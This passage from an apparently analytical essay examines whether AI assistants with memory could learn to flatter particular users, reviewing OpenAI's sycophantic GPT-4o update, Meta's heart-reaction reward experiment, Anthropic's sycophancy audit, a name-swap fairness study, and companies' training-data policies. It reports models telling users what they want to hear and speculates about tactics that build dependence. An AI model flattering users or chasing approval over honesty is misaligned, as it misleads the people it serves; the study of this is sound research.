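The flattery seems to have come from a policy that treats all users alike. OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behavior and doesn't report that the model flattered some kinds of user while giving others frank advice. It also doesn't say whether the training prompts included saved memories about users.

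Testing the model with swapped user profiles, both before and after training, could have helped settle the question. OpenAI had both versions of the model, but its account mentions no such test. Lambert considers features such as memory extremely hard to test because the company would have to invent users who cover the whole range of normal use. Williams and colleagues proposed running the tests on real users' stored memories, which would remove the need to invent users.

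The update is good evidence for the more limited claim that even ratings pooled from a vast number of users can shift a commercial model towards telling people what they want to hear. It is also evidence that the reward needs a strong counterweight to users' ratings, whether or not the model can tell users apart.

### Hearts and flattery in personal conversations

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows the same trade-off. Han and colleagues report that the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them but scored 16 percent lower on helpfulness. A version with a moderate weight received 9.7 percent more hearts and scored 4 percent lower. Even the larger gain was only about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, yet every user assigned to that version got the changed model.

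Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This could reflect a tactic aimed at lonely users. A simpler explanation is that the model became more cheerful and people in emotional conversations were already the most inclined to leave a heart. Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

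Anthropic found a similar concentration in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*). An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. It found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships.

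An audit like this can study real users, which simulated tests can't. But Claude might be more sycophantic about relationships because of the subject, or because the people who raise it tend to want agreement. Anthropic could look for targeting in the same data by comparing users who ask similar questions but have different stored memories.

### Swapping the name in ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six of the company's models reply differently to people whose names suggest a different gender or race. Names are the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory, and at the time ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

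The researchers collected 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and sorted most of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They then generated new replies to the same messages as if the users had other names. The model received the name as a stored memory or through custom instructions, in a line such as "My name is Ashley." They used only opening messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

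GPT-4o compared the replies in pairs without being told which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. For example, a request for "ECE" projects can bring ideas for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, and a stereotyped pair would send the first to a woman and the second to a man. Replies vary by chance, so some pairs will look stereotyped even if the name has no influence. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

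H = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

H is zero when the name makes no difference, however much the replies vary.

On a random sample of chats, H for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2 percent when users asked for a story, while the other five stayed below 1 percent on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies, such as accuracy or clarity. GPT-4o's judgments of gender stereotypes agreed well with human raters' (a correlation of 0.86), but its judgments of racial stereotypes agreed less well, so the generally low figures for race are less certain.

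With GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. Eloundou and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible cause is that OpenAI surrounded custom instructions with text telling the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request directly concerned it. That would agree with the student experiment in which instructions to personalize seemed to matter more than the personal information.

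The result most relevant to targeting comes from tests of four models before and after reinforcement learning, on 18 tasks and a random sample of chats. Reinforcement learning cut stereotype rates to about a fifth of their earlier level. The comparison closely resembles the before-and-after profile swap described earlier, with names in place of profiles. Here D would be negative, because training had made the models treat users more alike.

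This is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over easily to flattery. Few people would reward a chatbot for stereotyping them, and OpenAI's other reward signals presumably discourage it for everyone. The same training could still strengthen a difference that some users do reward. The researchers also acknowledge that other measures taken after the initial fine-tuning may have contributed. All six models date from before OpenAI added the thumbs signal that it partly blamed for the GPT-4o update.

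Swapping names would also reveal nothing about a harmful tactic used on a small group whose names were typical of the population.

### What the assistants remember in late 2026

Since that study, the main assistants have gained access to much more than a user's name. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT draws on chats, files and connected apps, and it now shows users some of the sources behind a personalized reply and lets them mark a source as relevant or not relevant. These marks are a new kind of feedback because they concern the use of a memory rather than the whole reply. OpenAI doesn't state on its memory page whether it trains on them.

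Claude's memory reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*. It is on by default for individual plans and, Anthropic states, for each member of most business organizations created from October 31, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that Claude now adds to its memory during a conversation and shares what it learns with Cowork, another Anthropic product. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude saves sensitive topics only if the user turns on a setting for them, and never saves some information, including criminal history and immigration status. These exclusions protect privacy, but the favorite-color experiment suggests that they would do less to prevent targeting.

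Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers saved information and instructions, past chats, connected apps and data that users import from other AI platforms. Gemini uses past chats unless the user turns this off, according to PPC Land's *Google Gemini now learns from your chats unless you turn it off*. Imported data can give an assistant a detailed picture of someone who has never used it before.

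### What companies may train on

Users can opt out of having OpenAI train on their chats and memories. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may still train on an entire conversation if the user leaves a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The same page mentions unspecified steps to reduce the personal information in training data. Those steps may not remove the ordinary details that can serve as cues.

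According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers Claude's individual plans, Anthropic trains on chats if the user allows it and may also train on conversations that users rate. It stores each rated conversation with any custom styles and conversation preferences. Before using the feedback, it removes the link to the user's ID, and it doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. For business products, Anthropic doesn't train on chats by default but may do so when someone rates a reply.

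Google (2026) states that it uses what people enter into Gemini to improve its models, depending on their settings. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, reports in its summary of the March 2026 changes to Google's terms (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*) that Google may also train on data from connected apps and on imported memories. This summary is weaker evidence than the terms themselves.

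In the table, "not disclosed" means that the company's help pages on training data don't answer the question.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on individual users' chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | Depends on the user's settings |
| Trains on rated conversations | May do so, even after an opt-out | May do so, without the user's ID | May train on feedback, according to ConductAtlas |
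| Trains on memories | May do so, unless the user opts out | Not disclosed | May train on imported memories, according to ConductAtlas |
| Keeps memories in the input when training on a rated reply | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, though it stores styles and preferences with the rating | No detail in ConductAtlas' summary |
| Gives memories to the reward model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No detail in ConductAtlas' summary |

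All three companies offer chats that they normally leave out of training. For example, Google promises in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that it won't use temporary chats to personalize Gemini or train its models. The model can still use tactics in these chats that it learned from other people.

### How far the five conditions hold

All three assistants clearly meet the condition that the model receives user context. The evidence that feedback depends on the user is weaker. OpenAI's account shows that ratings can favor agreement, and Meta's shows that reactions vary with the kind of conversation, but neither company reports how much users differ in their response to the same reply.

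It is harder to judge whether training examples keep the user's context. A company with permission to train on memories may not keep each memory next to the reply it influenced. For instance, it could use saved memories to teach a model to write better notes, but strip them from the conversations it uses for feedback training. Anthropic's terms come closest to an answer, because under them the company stores a user's written preferences, which are user context, with the rating. Removing the user's ID makes little difference to targeting, since targeting depends on information about what kind of person gave the rating, not their identity.

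There is least public evidence about whether the score reflects the context. Meta's reward model received earlier turns of the conversation, but Han and colleagues don't list a profile or memory among its inputs. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe that model's input.

In its announcement of ChatGPT's 2026 memory system, OpenAI describes an evaluation in which the model is "rewarded if it responds in a way that correctly uses the relevant context." The grader has to know the user's context to score such a reply. But OpenAI presents the evaluation as a way to measure memory, not as part of training, and the model is rewarded for getting a fact about the user right rather than for winning the user's approval.

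According to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the share of replies that followed users' preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026. The announcement includes no measure of whether the new system makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with users when they are wrong. A developer who tracked only how often replies followed preferences could easily mistake deference to users for good memory.

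Anthropic keeps a rating separate from the user's other conversations, which should prevent it from directly rewarding a reply for approval that arrives in another session a week later. Meta hasn't trained on such long-term effects in the work by Han and colleagues, who suggest exploring retention and trust as signals but warn that retention is much harder to model than heart reactions.

Long-term effects can also influence which version a company releases. OpenAI compares candidate versions on usage patterns as well as ratings. This comparison could favor a version that builds dependence if each user stays with one version throughout, as in the earlier two-session example.
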